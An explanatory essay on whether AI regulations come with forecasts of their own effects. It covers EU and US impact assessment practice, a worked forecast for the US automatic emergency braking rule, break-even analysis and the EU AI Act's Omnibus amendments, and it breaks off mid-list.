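# Do AI Regulations Come With Forecasts of Their Own Effects?

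## What an impact assessment is, and when it contains a forecast

An impact assessment is a government's analysis of a rule's likely effects, made before the government adopts the rule. US federal agencies call theirs a regulatory impact analysis. Officials describe a problem, compare several ways of dealing with it, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. The practice is older than any AI rule. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis*, President Reagan gave it a lasting form in the United States by executive order, and President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 replaced Reagan's order but kept most of its core.

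Governments have begun to regulate AI, and some of their rules come with an impact assessment. Even a long and careful assessment can lack a forecast, such as an estimate of roughly how much the rule will reduce a particular harm. Without a stated expected effect, no one can later check whether the rule met its own standard, and supporters and critics can each cite whichever results suit them.

### The AI rules in question

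The most comprehensive of these rules is the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as some forms of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it). AI systems count as high-risk if they have a use the Act lists, such as hiring, or are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. They must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots and deepfakes have a lighter duty of disclosure, and most other systems have almost no new duties. General-purpose AI models, mainly large language models, can be used for many tasks and have duties of their own. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the AI Omnibus,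 an amending regulation that the EU agreed in 2026, moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

A US executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it takes effect without a vote in Congress. Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods abroad without a government licence. For AI, the most important of these goods are the advanced chips that developers use to train and run their models.

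### Who writes an assessment and who checks it

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU laws. Under its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), the directorate-general (department) that prepares a rule also leads the writing of its impact assessment. A steering group from other departments contributes, and outside contractors may supply studies.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then reviews the draft. The European Commission's *What it does*, a web page on the Board's role, describes it as an independent body within the Commission. A draft needs a positive opinion from the Board before it can go to the other departments for formal consultation. After two negative opinions, only the vice-president responsible for better regulation can let the proposal go forward. The Commission publishes the Board's opinions. These rules are internal to the Commission and create no legal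 duty towards anyone outside it.

In April 2026 the Commission changed the Board's role. Under the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Board still gives a formal verdict on major proposals, but it only recommends improvements to "targeted" ones, which leave the aims of an existing law largely unchanged. The Commission expects the change to bring more proposals under review. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) interprets it as making permanent the way the Commission worked in its first year, when it pushed several laws through by urgent procedures. Both may be right, but a recommendation cannot delay a proposal with a weak forecast the way a negative opinion can. The Commission has promised new guidelines to reflect the change, though in August 2026 the European Commission's *Better regulation* page still listed the 2021 text.

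The assessment the Board approves covers a draft of the law. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then amend the draft, often heavily, and the European Commission complains that they do not assess the effects of their amendments. Parliament used to carry out some such assessments but has stopped, and the Council has never made one. Any forecast in the original assessment may therefore describe a version of the law that was never adopted. For example, negotiators added the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models after the Commission had published its assessment.

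In the United States, the agency that drafts a regulation also writes the analysis, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget, within the president's executive office. It reviews significant rules both as proposals and in final form, and for the most expensive ones it also examines the economic analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA also helps ensure that rules reflect the president's policies and priorities. The office that checks an agency's forecast therefore has a stake in the policy, which makes it a different kind of reviewer from the Board. Until 2025, OIRA did not review the rules of independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up to be partly outside the president's control. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing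 Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) now requires those agencies to submit their rules too.

The American instructions on method have been less stable. The main one, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. The Harvard specialist Robinson writes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the Biden administration proposed an update in April 2023 and completed it that November, and that the Trump administration withdrew it early in 2025. The 2003 version then came back into force.

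An OIRA memo of October 2025 went further for deregulatory rules. It cut the time for reviewing them from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for repeals of rules that the administration considers plainly unlawful. It also listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, among them "increases in the scope of private freedom". The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) objects that OIRA will have almost no time to weigh in. The list is the larger problem for anyone who wants to check forecasts, because nobody can compare an unquantified benefit to what happened.

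### The usual parts

The European Commission requires its officials to answer seven questions in an impact assessment. What is the problem? Why should the EU act rather than its member states? What should the policy achieve? What are the options? What economic, social and environmental impacts would each have, and on whom? How do the options compare? How will the Commission monitor and evaluate the result? American practice is similar. The Mercatus Center advises agencies to start with the outcome they want, find the causes of the problem, list a wide range of options, and weigh the pros and cons of each before deciding.

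One example is the impact assessment that the Commission published with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The European Commission's three-page *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) describes four problems. Some AI systems create new risks to safety and fundamental rights, authorities find existing law hard to enforce against them, companies face legal uncertainty, and national governments may respond with rules that split the single market. The options range from a voluntary label, through separate rules for particular sectors, to mandatory requirements for every AI application. The Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated the costs of that option in euros but described the benefits only in words, and it committed to reviewing the law five years after it starts to apply.

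Every estimate depends on the baseline, which is what officials expect to happen if the rule is not adopted, but the baseline has no heading of its own in those three pages. The European Commission wants a "dynamic" baseline, one that changes over time as other policies take effect and expected events occur. Today's figures are not enough, because the world would have changed even without the rule.

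An assessment can have all these parts and still lack a forecast, because its main purpose is to help someone choose between options. An official can argue that requirements for all AI applications would burden harmless products and that a voluntary label would leave dangerous ones alone, and may reasonably choose the middle option without predicting how much harm any of the three would prevent. The European Commission calls an impact assessment an aid to decision-making and expects officials to quantify effects where that is feasible and proportionate. Its methods manual, *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), says officials should assess significant impacts quantitatively "if possible".

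### Baseline, effect, output and outcome

Suppose house fires injure 40 people a year in a town, and the council is considering a rule that every landlord must fit smoke alarms. Injuries would probably fall anyway, because owners are replacing old wiring and fewer tenants smoke. The council's officials expect 34 injuries in 2030 without the rule, which is the baseline, and 25 with it. The rule's expected causal effect is the difference, nine fewer injuries. Someone who compared 2030 with today would attribute 15 fewer injuries to the rule, but six of those would be avoided without it, through rewiring and less smoking.

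The officials can now make two kinds of prediction. "If we adopt the rule, there will be 25 injuries in 2030" is a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome if the council adopts the rule. "The rule will prevent nine injuries in 2030" is a causal forecast, which predicts how much the rule will change the outcome compared with the baseline. Suppose the council adopts the rule and there are 30 injuries in 2030. The conditional forecast was wrong by five. The causal forecast could still be exactly right, if the winter was bitter and many people bought cheap heaters, so that there would have been 39 injuries without the alarms. And if there were exactly 25 injuries but there would have been 25 without the rule too, the causal forecast would be wrong even though the conditional forecast was right.

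The example also shows the difference between outputs and outcomes. An output is what a rule makes people do, such as landlords fitting alarms and filing certificates. An outcome is what happens in the world as a result, in this case fewer injuries. A rule can produce an output without the outcome, as when a landlord fits an alarm with a dead battery. The outputs of AI rules tend to be documents, audits and registrations, which a regulator can easily count, while the outcomes are harms that did not occur, such as injuries, accidents and wrongful loan refusals.

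The difference between the two kinds of forecast matters when governments evaluate their rules afterwards. The European Commission tells its evaluators to compare the situation it expected with the actual one, using the original impact assessment if there is one. If the assessment contained only a conditional forecast, that comparison mixes the rule's effect with everything else that changed in the meantime. The Commission also asks evaluators what difference EU action made, but if they start without a baseline, they have to reconstruct one years later, knowing how things turned out.

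### A five-part test

A statement in an impact assessment is a causal forecast that someone can check if it has all of the following:

1. A named outcome. "Injuries from AI-guided machinery" will do, and "safety" will not.
2. A baseline, so that the claim concerns the difference the rule makes.
3. A size, with a range. A single figure will almost certainly be wrong, and a range that covers every possible result cannot be.
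4. A date. Without one, a defender of the rule can always reply that the effect is still to come.
5. A way of measuring, fixed in advance. If a rule obliges companies to report incidents, reported incidents will rise even while real ones fall, so the choice of data can decide the verdict.

Full answers to the Commission's seven questions would supply most of what a forecast needs. Officials have to state their criteria for success, estimate the impacts, and arrange for monitoring. They don't have to give a date by which the effect should appear, and they have to estimate its size only where feasible.

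Three invented sentences show how the test works. The first is "In 2030 the rule will prevent between 40 and 120 of the 400 serious injuries that AI-guided machinery would otherwise cause in EU workplaces, as counted in national accident registers." It passes because an evaluator could show it to be wrong, for instance by concluding in 2031 that the rule had prevented only ten injuries. The evaluator would have to estimate the 400 injuries again, for example from workplaces the rule doesn't cover, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

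The second sentence, "The rule will make AI systems safer and strengthen public trust in them," fails because it has none of the five parts. "Safer" could refer to injuries, discrimination or security flaws, and no figures from 2030 would contradict the claim. The claim may well be right, but nobody will be able to show that from this sentence.

The third sentence forecasts only cost: "In 2030 the rule will cost firms between €200 million and €300 million more than they would have spent without it, as measured by a survey of their compliance spending." It has a baseline, a size with a range, a date and a method, so it is a good causal forecast of spending. It gives no information about safety, since the cost would be the same whether the rule prevented a hundred injuries or none. An assessment can therefore pass the test on cost and fail it on safety, so a reader has to apply the test to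 each effect separately.

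## How a forecast of a safety effect is calculated

Officials who want to forecast a safety effect usually multiply four numbers:

harms prevented per year = yearly harms in the baseline × share of those harms that the rule covers × share of covered cases in which people comply × effectiveness of the required measure

Effectiveness is the share of harms that the measure prevents where people apply it. In the smoke alarm example, the council's officials expected 34 injuries in 2030 without the rule. Suppose 60% of them would happen in rented homes, 90% of landlords would fit a working alarm, and an alarm prevents half the injuries in a home that has one. The rule would then prevent about nine injuries (34 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5).

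The forecast is the product of four numbers, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. An official who overestimates effectiveness by a factor of two will forecast twice as many prevented injuries as they should, even if the other three numbers are accurate.

### A worked case: automatic emergency braking

In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in all new cars and light trucks. Cameras or radar detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and software applies the brakes if the driver doesn't, or brakes harder if the driver brakes too gently. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA forecasts that the rule will prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries.

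NHTSA started from two federal databases, one covering fatal crashes and the other holding a sample of police-reported crashes. It then removed the crashes that the required system might not affect, as its 2023 proposal explains. Among rear-end crashes, it kept only those in which one light vehicle drove straight into the back of another. It dropped pile-ups, collisions with heavy trucks, and cases where the driver swerved, since some systems stop braking when the driver steers. That left 394 deaths a year, or 15% of all deaths in rear-end crashes. Similar filters left about 2,600 pedestrian deaths, or 43% of the pedestrian total. Together, the covered crashes accounted for 8.4% of US road deaths.

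Effectiveness was harder to estimate, because most existing cars did not meet the new standard. The agency modelled each type of rear-end crash twice, once with the braking system that carmakers would have installed anyway and once with a system that met the standard. It separated crashes by whether the car ahead had stopped, was moving slowly or was slowing down, and by whether the driver braked. For each case it estimated the speed at impact and the risk of injury at that speed. The rule's estimated effect is the difference in injury risk between the two systems.

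For pedestrians, NHTSA assumed that a compliant car travelling at up to 45 mph would stop 55 centimetres short of anyone standing in or walking along its path. For people crossing the road, it looked at where on the front of the car the collisions happen, because this shows how long the person had been in the car's path and so how much time the system had to brake. It then reduced the pedestrian estimates by an assumed 10% to allow for conditions such as bad weather and worn tyres.

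Studies of real traffic gave NHTSA some reassurance that the systems work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found 50% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with collision warning and automatic braking. A University of Michigan study of 3.8 million General Motors vehicles estimated a 46% reduction. Such studies can also correct earlier estimates. In 2008 NHTSA estimated that warning systems without automatic braking were 15% effective, and IIHS later measured 27%.

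The forecast for the rule is much lower than 46% or 50%. The rule is expected to prevent 124 of the 394 covered deaths in rear-end crashes, or 31%, and 238 of the covered pedestrian deaths, a little over 9%. One reason is that many new vehicles already had automatic braking. Twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market had promised in 2016 to make low-speed systems standard, and about 90% of the new light vehicles built in 2022 had one. The agency included these systems in its baseline, so it could credit the rule only with the extra benefit of better ones, mainly at higher speeds and in the dark.

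This forecast does well on most of the five-part test. The outcomes are deaths and injuries in particular types of crash, the baseline includes what carmakers would have done voluntarily, and the crash databases already exist. But NHTSA gives the size of the effect only as "at least 362 lives," without a range.

It is also unclear when the 362 deaths would be prevented. The executive summary gives 362 as a yearly figure, but the section on benefits gives it as the total over the lifetime of one model year's cars. The two agree only once nearly every car on the road meets the standard, which will take well over a decade from the first year of compliance. An evaluator who looked for 362 fewer deaths in that first year would wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

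Even the full effect would be hard to see in national totals. In 2019, 36,355 people died on US roads, so 362 fewer deaths would be a drop of about 1%, and the total rose by 7% the next year. An evaluator would need to count only the covered crash types and compare cars that meet the standard with cars that don't.

### Putting a money value on harm

To compare 362 deaths with a cost in dollars, an agency needs a price for each death and injury. Economists estimate the price of a death from what people pay for small reductions in risk, or from the extra wages they accept for small increases. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure, in 2020 dollars, and calls it the value of a statistical life. Because it adds up the value of many small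 reductions in risk, it isn't the amount a person would accept to die.

To calculate the benefit, NHTSA valued each prevented death at about $11.9 million and each prevented injury according to five grades of severity, from about $66,000 for the lightest to $6.4 million for the most severe. The benefit totaled $9.19 billion, and prevented deaths made up less than half of it. More than 20,000 of the prevented injuries were in the lightest grade, and together they were worth $1.36 billion.

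The agency next discounts the benefits, because they arrive later than the costs. A buyer who pays for a braking system in 2029 may not avoid an injury until 2040. NHTSA's discounting reduced the $9.19 billion to $7.61 billion at a rate of 3% a year and to $6.18 billion at 7%. The cost was $354 million a year, mostly for better software in every new vehicle, plus a radar in the 5% that need a second sensor. Even at the higher discount rate, the benefits were about 17 times the cost.

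That ratio matters more than the exact total, because the rule would still cover its costs if it prevented only 6% of the forecast deaths and injuries (about 22 deaths and 1,460 injuries). The forecast could be far too high without changing the decision.

The money total can also change when the predicted effect on safety does not. The agency's estimates of deaths and injuries were the same in the 2023 proposal and the final rule, but their value at the 3% rate rose from $6.80 billion to $7.61 billion. Almost all of the increase must come from higher dollar values for each death and injury. A later check of the forecast should therefore use the deaths and injuries rather than the money total.

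The range in the rule's summary of net benefits, $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, also comes entirely from the discount rate and doesn't reflect uncertainty about how well the brakes work. To include that uncertainty, an analyst would give each input a range, draw a value from each range, multiply the values, repeat this many thousands of times, and report the interval that contains, say, 90% of the results.

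### The braking rule in 2026

Nobody can yet check the forecast, because carmakers don't have to comply until 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying that date to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final, but the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

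NHTSA's reason for the delay bears on the forecast's estimate of how well the braking systems work. The agency says preliminary tests on 2025 models show that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light, conditions in which it expected much of the rule's benefit. Its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The baseline has also changed, because more new vehicles now have automatic braking without the rule. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers have met the last part of their voluntary pledge, for heavier pickups and vans.

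*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and says it "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways". The original forecast was that the standard would save 362 lives over the lifetime of each model year, so a two-year delay would lead to roughly 724 more deaths at most. The real figure would be lower if many cars met the standard early, as the agency predicted in 2024. It would also be lower if carmakers could not have met the standard by 2029, because then the forecast of 362 was too high for those years. The announcement does not estimate how many lives the delay would affect.

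### The same calculation for an invented AI rule

Suppose a government wants to require independent testing of AI systems that make decisions about people or control machinery. In this invented example, officials expect 2,000 harmful incidents a year without the rule. The rule covers systems responsible for 60% of them, or 1,200. Firms responsible for 80% of those 1,200 comply, so testing could affect 960 incidents. Nobody knows how well the testing works, so the officials assume that it prevents between 10% and 50% of the 960. They therefore forecast that the rule will prevent between 96 and 480 incidents a year.

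The 80% has to be a share of incidents, not of firms. Suppose that 80% of firms comply, but the careless 20% that don't are responsible for half of the covered incidents. Then the testing reaches 600 incidents instead of 960, and the forecast falls to between 60 and 300. Using the share of firms that comply, which a regulator can get from its files, would overstate the effect.

The baseline may be uncertain as well. If the true number of incidents could be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000, the forecast with the original coverage and compliance ranges from 48 to 960, a twentyfold difference. That range reflects the uncertainty, but almost any result an evaluator found would fit inside it.

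Officials in this position can use break-even analysis, which starts from the rule's cost and calculates how much harm the rule must prevent for its benefits to equal that cost. If the rule costs €300 million a year and the average incident does €1 million of harm, the rule has to prevent 300 incidents a year. The testing reaches 960, so it must prevent 300 ÷ 960, or about 31%, of the incidents it reaches.

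| Effectiveness of testing | Incidents prevented | Value of harm prevented | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | €96 million | −€204 million |
| 31% | 300 | €300 million | 0 |
| 50% | 480 | €480 million | +€180 million |

The officials no longer have to say how effective the testing is, only whether it is likely to prevent more than 31% of the incidents it reaches. Sometimes this is enough to reject a rule. If the rule cost €1.2 billion a year, testing would have to prevent 125% of the incidents it reached, which is impossible, so the rule could not be justified on these harms alone. In the actual example, 31% is inside the range of 10% to 50%, so the officials know they need to find out how effective the testing is, but not yet whether to adopt the rule.

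### Break-even analysis in the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK government used the method for the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media sites, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. In *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated the cost at about £3 billion over ten years. It concluded that the Act would break even if it reduced a set of online harms by 1.3%, with a range from 0.9% to 1.7%. These harms included child sexual abuse, cyberstalking, hate crime, the sale of illegal drugs, and fraud that spreads through users' posts. The department also calculated that the benefits would be 2.3 times the costs if harm fell by 3%, and 3.8 times if it fell by 5%.

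A 1.3% reduction may be easy to achieve, but the department didn't forecast it. The 3% and 5% reductions are also illustrations. An evaluator who later found a 0.5% reduction could conclude that the Act hadn't paid for itself on these harms, but not that it had fallen short of a forecast.

The threshold also changed while the law was in preparation, falling from 3.1% in *The Online Safety Bill*, the assessment of the 2021 draft, to 2.1% in the next assessment and 1.3% by 2024. Costs rose over this period, which alone would have raised the threshold. *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body that reviews UK impact assessments, explains the last drop. The Home Office had raised its estimate of the harms from £135 billion to £254 billion over ten years, mainly because it now believed that cyberstalking was much more common. A larger estimate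 of harm lowers the percentage reduction needed to cover a given cost, so this drop did not reflect any new evidence about whether the Act would work.

The RPC rated the assessment "fit for purpose", but that rating covers only the estimate of costs to business and the analysis of small firms, not the safety case. The committee rated the cost-benefit analysis separately, as satisfactory, and wanted the break-even calculation to rely less on harms that are already crimes. It also asked for a stronger assessment of AI-generated content, because traditional moderation methods such as keyword filters may not keep up with it. AI could therefore make a measure less effective than the estimate officials used in the formula.

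### What evidence exists for AI

The braking forecast was based on decades of crash records, sales figures, track tests and comparisons of real cars. An official making the same calculation for an AI rule will find far less data for every input.

The baseline requires a count of incidents. Police record nearly every fatal crash, but many AI harms leave no record. A person wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that software was involved. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news reports, so their totals depend on what journalists cover. Legal duties to report serious incidents should eventually help, but changing how incidents are counted makes it hard to compare years before and after the change. Even road crash data have this problem. The estimated number of people injured on US roads rose from 2.46 million in 2015 to 3.06 million in 2016, when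 the government switched to a new sampling system.

The AI baseline is even harder to estimate because AI use is growing quickly. NHTSA could use the average of recent years to predict future years because driving changes slowly. If AI incidents double each year, 2,000 this year become 8,000 in two years, and the invented rule would then prevent between 384 and 1,920, four times the original forecast. An official who used this year's count would understate the benefit in that case, but might overstate it if AI systems become safer as they spread.

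Coverage depends on how many systems are in use, what they do, and which of them cause the harm. Americans bought an average of 15.7 million light vehicles a year between 2011 and 2020, and each one has its own registration number. AI systems are harder to count because one model can run inside thousands of products, and a company may not know that a supplier has added it. The AI Act will require providers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, which should let officials count those systems, but not measure how often people use them or how many incidents each one causes.

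Compliance is difficult to predict because people can avoid a rule. Someone who wants to generate fraudulent messages can switch to a model whose developer does no testing, whereas a careless driver doesn't go looking for a car without automatic brakes. The RPC warned of the same problem in online safety, where harmful content might move to small platforms that lack the resources or the will to comply. Every firm that the regulator inspects may then comply fully while total harm falls only a little.

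The largest gap is in evidence of effectiveness. AI audits, documentation and model testing have no equivalent of the IIHS comparisons of crash rates in cars with and without automatic braking. The three measures also work in different ways, so evidence about one would be of little use in estimating the effectiveness of the others.

Documentation prevents harm only if someone reads it and acts on it. A buyer might learn from a system's instructions that it performs badly on a certain group of patients and decide not to use it for them. No one can estimate how often this happens by counting documents.

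For an audit to prevent an incident, the auditor has to find the fault and the firm has to fix it before it does harm. An official could measure these two steps separately. If auditors find half of the faults that would cause incidents and firms fix 60% of those, the effectiveness is 30%, just short of the 31% that the invented rule needs. Researchers could estimate the first number by planting known faults in systems and sending the systems to auditors. Regulators could collect the second by checking later whether firms had made the repairs.

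Model testing is the closest AI equivalent to what NHTSA did. Developers and outside evaluators run a model on prepared tasks and record how often it gives dangerous instructions, makes an error or works around a restriction, so they can tell whether one version fails less often than another. NHTSA could convert a lower speed at impact into a lower risk of injury, but there is no established way to convert a drop in a model's test failure rate from 4% to 2% into a number of injuries or frauds prevented. People use the system in situations that the test didn't include, they may not act on its mistakes, and the developer may change the model a month later.

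An official could still forecast the safety effect of some narrow AI rules. When AI runs a factory machine, national accident registers record serious injuries, the employer knows which machines it has, and engineers can test whether the machine stops for a person in its way. A rule for such machines is fairly similar to the braking rule, much more so than a rule about hiring software or general-purpose models.

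### Rare catastrophes

The method is hardest to apply to very large harms that have never happened, such as an AI system helping someone start a pandemic, because there is no yearly count to put into the formula. Analysts usually use an expected loss instead, which is the probability of the event in a year times the damage it would do.

Suppose that a catastrophe would do €1 trillion of damage. If its probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is €1 billion a year, and a rule that costs €300 million a year breaks even if it reduces the risk by 30%. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is €10 million a year, and the same rule could not break even on this risk even by eliminating it. Two well-informed people could easily disagree about which probability is right, and experience would hardly help to settle the question, because the chance of seeing no catastrophe in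 ten years without the rule is 99% on the higher estimate and 99.99% on the lower one.

Catastrophes are also hard to value. The $11.6 million value of a statistical life comes from small risks to separate people. There is no good reason to think that multiplying it by a city's population captures the full loss of the city, since survivors would also lose hospitals, supply chains and government. Discounting lowers the value assigned to distant harms. At 3% a year, €1 of damage in 50 years counts as about 23 cents today, and at 7% as about 3 cents, so the choice of rate can change the value of preventing a distant catastrophe by a factor of nearly seven.

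Break-even analysis can still make the disagreement more precise. If the rule costs €300 million a year and the damage would be €1 trillion, the rule breaks even when it reduces the yearly probability of that damage by 3 in 10,000. Someone who thinks the probability is already lower than that should reject the rule, unless it has other benefits. For someone who puts it at 1 in 100, the rule only has to remove 3% of the risk to break even.

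## Which AI rules must be assessed before adoption

Whether an AI rule comes with an estimate of its effects depends mainly on who makes it. The European Commission normally has to assess the laws it proposes, and US agencies have to assess their major regulations. The European Parliament, the Council, the US president, Congress and the American state legislatures can adopt or change an AI rule without predicting what it will do.

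### When the Commission has to assess a proposal

The European Commission's rules call for an impact assessment if a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental impacts and the Commission has more than one option to choose from. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) describes two ways the Commission can proceed without one. (The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions.) The Commission can argue that a proposal does not meet those conditions, as it did for the AI Omnibus, where it said there were no options to compare. Or it can accept that the proposal meets them and make an exception "for good reasons", such as political urgency, confidentiality or security. It cited urgency for several other recent laws. The commissioner responsible for better regulation decides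 on exceptions.

The Commission and the Ombudsman disagree about how binding the rules are. The Commission regards them as tools that it applies in proportion to the case. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, argues that the Commission limited its own discretion by publishing them. She cites judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may not depart from its own published rules without giving reasons. In her view, the Commission may skip an assessment only if it explains why.

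According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a think-tank paper critical of the Commission, the Court does not always require a formal impact assessment, but lawmakers need enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. A missing assessment therefore doesn't make a law invalid, though it can make the law easier to challenge.

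### Duties that negotiators add

Parliament and the Council have promised to assess less than the European Commission has. Under a 2016 agreement among the three institutions, Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". In April 2026 the Commission proposed a stricter practice, in which the institutions would agree on what counts as a substantial amendment, such as a new reporting duty or an extension to very small firms. Whichever institution proposed one would estimate the costs or savings with a simple method and present them in a short template. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to this. The proposed method is much more specific about costs than about benefits.

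The AI Act shows how much an assessment can leave out under the existing practice. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use, so it set no specific duties for language models with no particular use. In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that covered general-purpose AI. The position left the detailed requirements to a Commission act that would be adopted later, after a detailed impact assessment. Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties directly on the developers of large models. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on documentation duties for all general-purpose models and extra duties, including testing and incident reporting, for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

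Negotiators dropped the Council's idea of assessing these requirements first. None of the three institutions published an estimate of what the final duties would cost developers or how much harm they would prevent. An assessment could have compared thresholds, for instance by estimating how many models a threshold of 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations would cover, and what testing those models would change.

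The 2021 assessment also did not cover the duty on companies to ensure "AI literacy", meaning that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, because Parliament and the Council added it later. The Commission estimated the duty's cost in November 2025, as part of an argument for abolishing it.

### What a negative opinion can and cannot stop

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews assessments, so the proposals it sees depend largely on the rules above. Its reviews of the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud providers, show how it can respond to a weak assessment. The Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains all three verdicts.

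The department in charge submitted its first draft in December 2025, and the Board discussed it on 14 January 2026. The Board found that the draft did not establish why European providers were losing market share, did not clearly define the proposed measures, and did not support the causal links between the measures and their intended results. It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and told the department to put a money value only on benefits that it could clearly link to the measures and support with evidence.

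The Board also rejected the second draft, submitted on 25 February. The estimated benefits still looked too high, and the department had acknowledged that some of its assumptions, such as how much market share European providers would gain, were arbitrary. The Board objected that these assumptions seemed to drive the results.

Even then, the department could ask the Commission's political leadership whether to go ahead. It submitted a third draft on 30 April. The Board approved it but asked for further changes, such as including the cost of moving data and software to new providers in the summary of costs.

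The Board thus held up the proposal for at least three and a half months and made the officials rewrite their forecast twice.

The Commission alone decides whether a proposal is major, "targeted" or urgent, so the Board has no say in whether it gets the full procedure. Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) calls the Board's exclusion from judging urgency a "fundamental gap", because that decision largely determines how closely the Board can examine a proposal. The objection is a good one, since a department with a weak forecast has a reason to ask for the lighter procedure, and no independent body checks whether the request is justified.

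### The AI Omnibus: the reason for having no assessment

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger digital package, which also amends EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. For AI, the main proposals were to:

- delay the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, up to a final deadline;
- replace the companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments to encourage training;
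- end the registration of AI systems that are used in a high-risk area but that their providers judge not to be high-risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work;
- move the supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office.

The European Commission made no impact assessment for its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It explained that the amendments were "technical in nature" and only improved the implementation of rules that politicians had already agreed, and that there were no options that could "meaningfully be tested and compared".

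The negotiations make that hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council chose different options from the Commission's on several points. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), agreed in June 2026, starts the high-risk rules on fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready. It weakens companies' literacy duty and simplifies their registration duty, whereas the Commission wanted to remove both. It also gives existing generative AI systems four extra months to mark their output as AI-generated, instead of the six the Commission proposed. Officials could have compared all of these options in 2025, and they could certainly have compared the proposal with leaving the law unchanged.

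### The AI Omnibus: the savings

Instead of an impact assessment, the European Commission published its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which estimates that the whole digital package could save businesses up to €1.34 billion a year, plus a one-off €1.04 billion. The Commission concludes that businesses would save "at least" €5 billion by the end of 2029 if the laws took effect by early 2027. Three years of savings plus the one-off amount come to just over €5 billion, but the yearly figure is a maximum, so the total should be a maximum too.

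The AI part comes to between €297 million and €433 million a year, from five calculations:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year | Law agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End companies' literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Companies must still support staff literacy |
| Delay high-risk rules until standards exist | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Delay to fixed dates |
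| Move some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million (public authorities) | Kept, with exceptions |
| Give mid-sized firms simpler paperwork | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Kept |
| End registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Simpler registration |

The literacy duty accounts for between half and three quarters of the total, but there is little evidence for its figure. The Commission received 44 responses to a survey of members of the AI Pact, a group of companies that had volunteered to comply early. About 36% of those who answered the question expected the duty to cost them up to €10,000 a year. Large companies dominated the sample, so the Commission reduced the average to "up to" €1,000 per company, on top of the training that companies would provide anyway. The Commission was right to exclude that voluntary training,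 but no data in the document support €1,000 over, say, €200, which would reduce the saving to about €45 million.

The Commission also states that the literacy duty "does not achieve its objective", a causal claim about a rule that had been in force for only nine months. The Commission based this on consultations about unclear requirements and the burden on companies, and it cites no measurement of whether employees understood AI better or made fewer mistakes with it.

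The delay of the high-risk rules has a more complicated calculation. In its 2021 assessment, the Commission had estimated that providers would spend €100–500 million a year on complying, plus about €100 million on verification. It then asked AI Pact members how much more they would spend if the rules applied before standards were ready:

- 20% expected an increase of more than 80%;
- 13.33% expected 50–80%;
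- 26.67% expected 20–50%;
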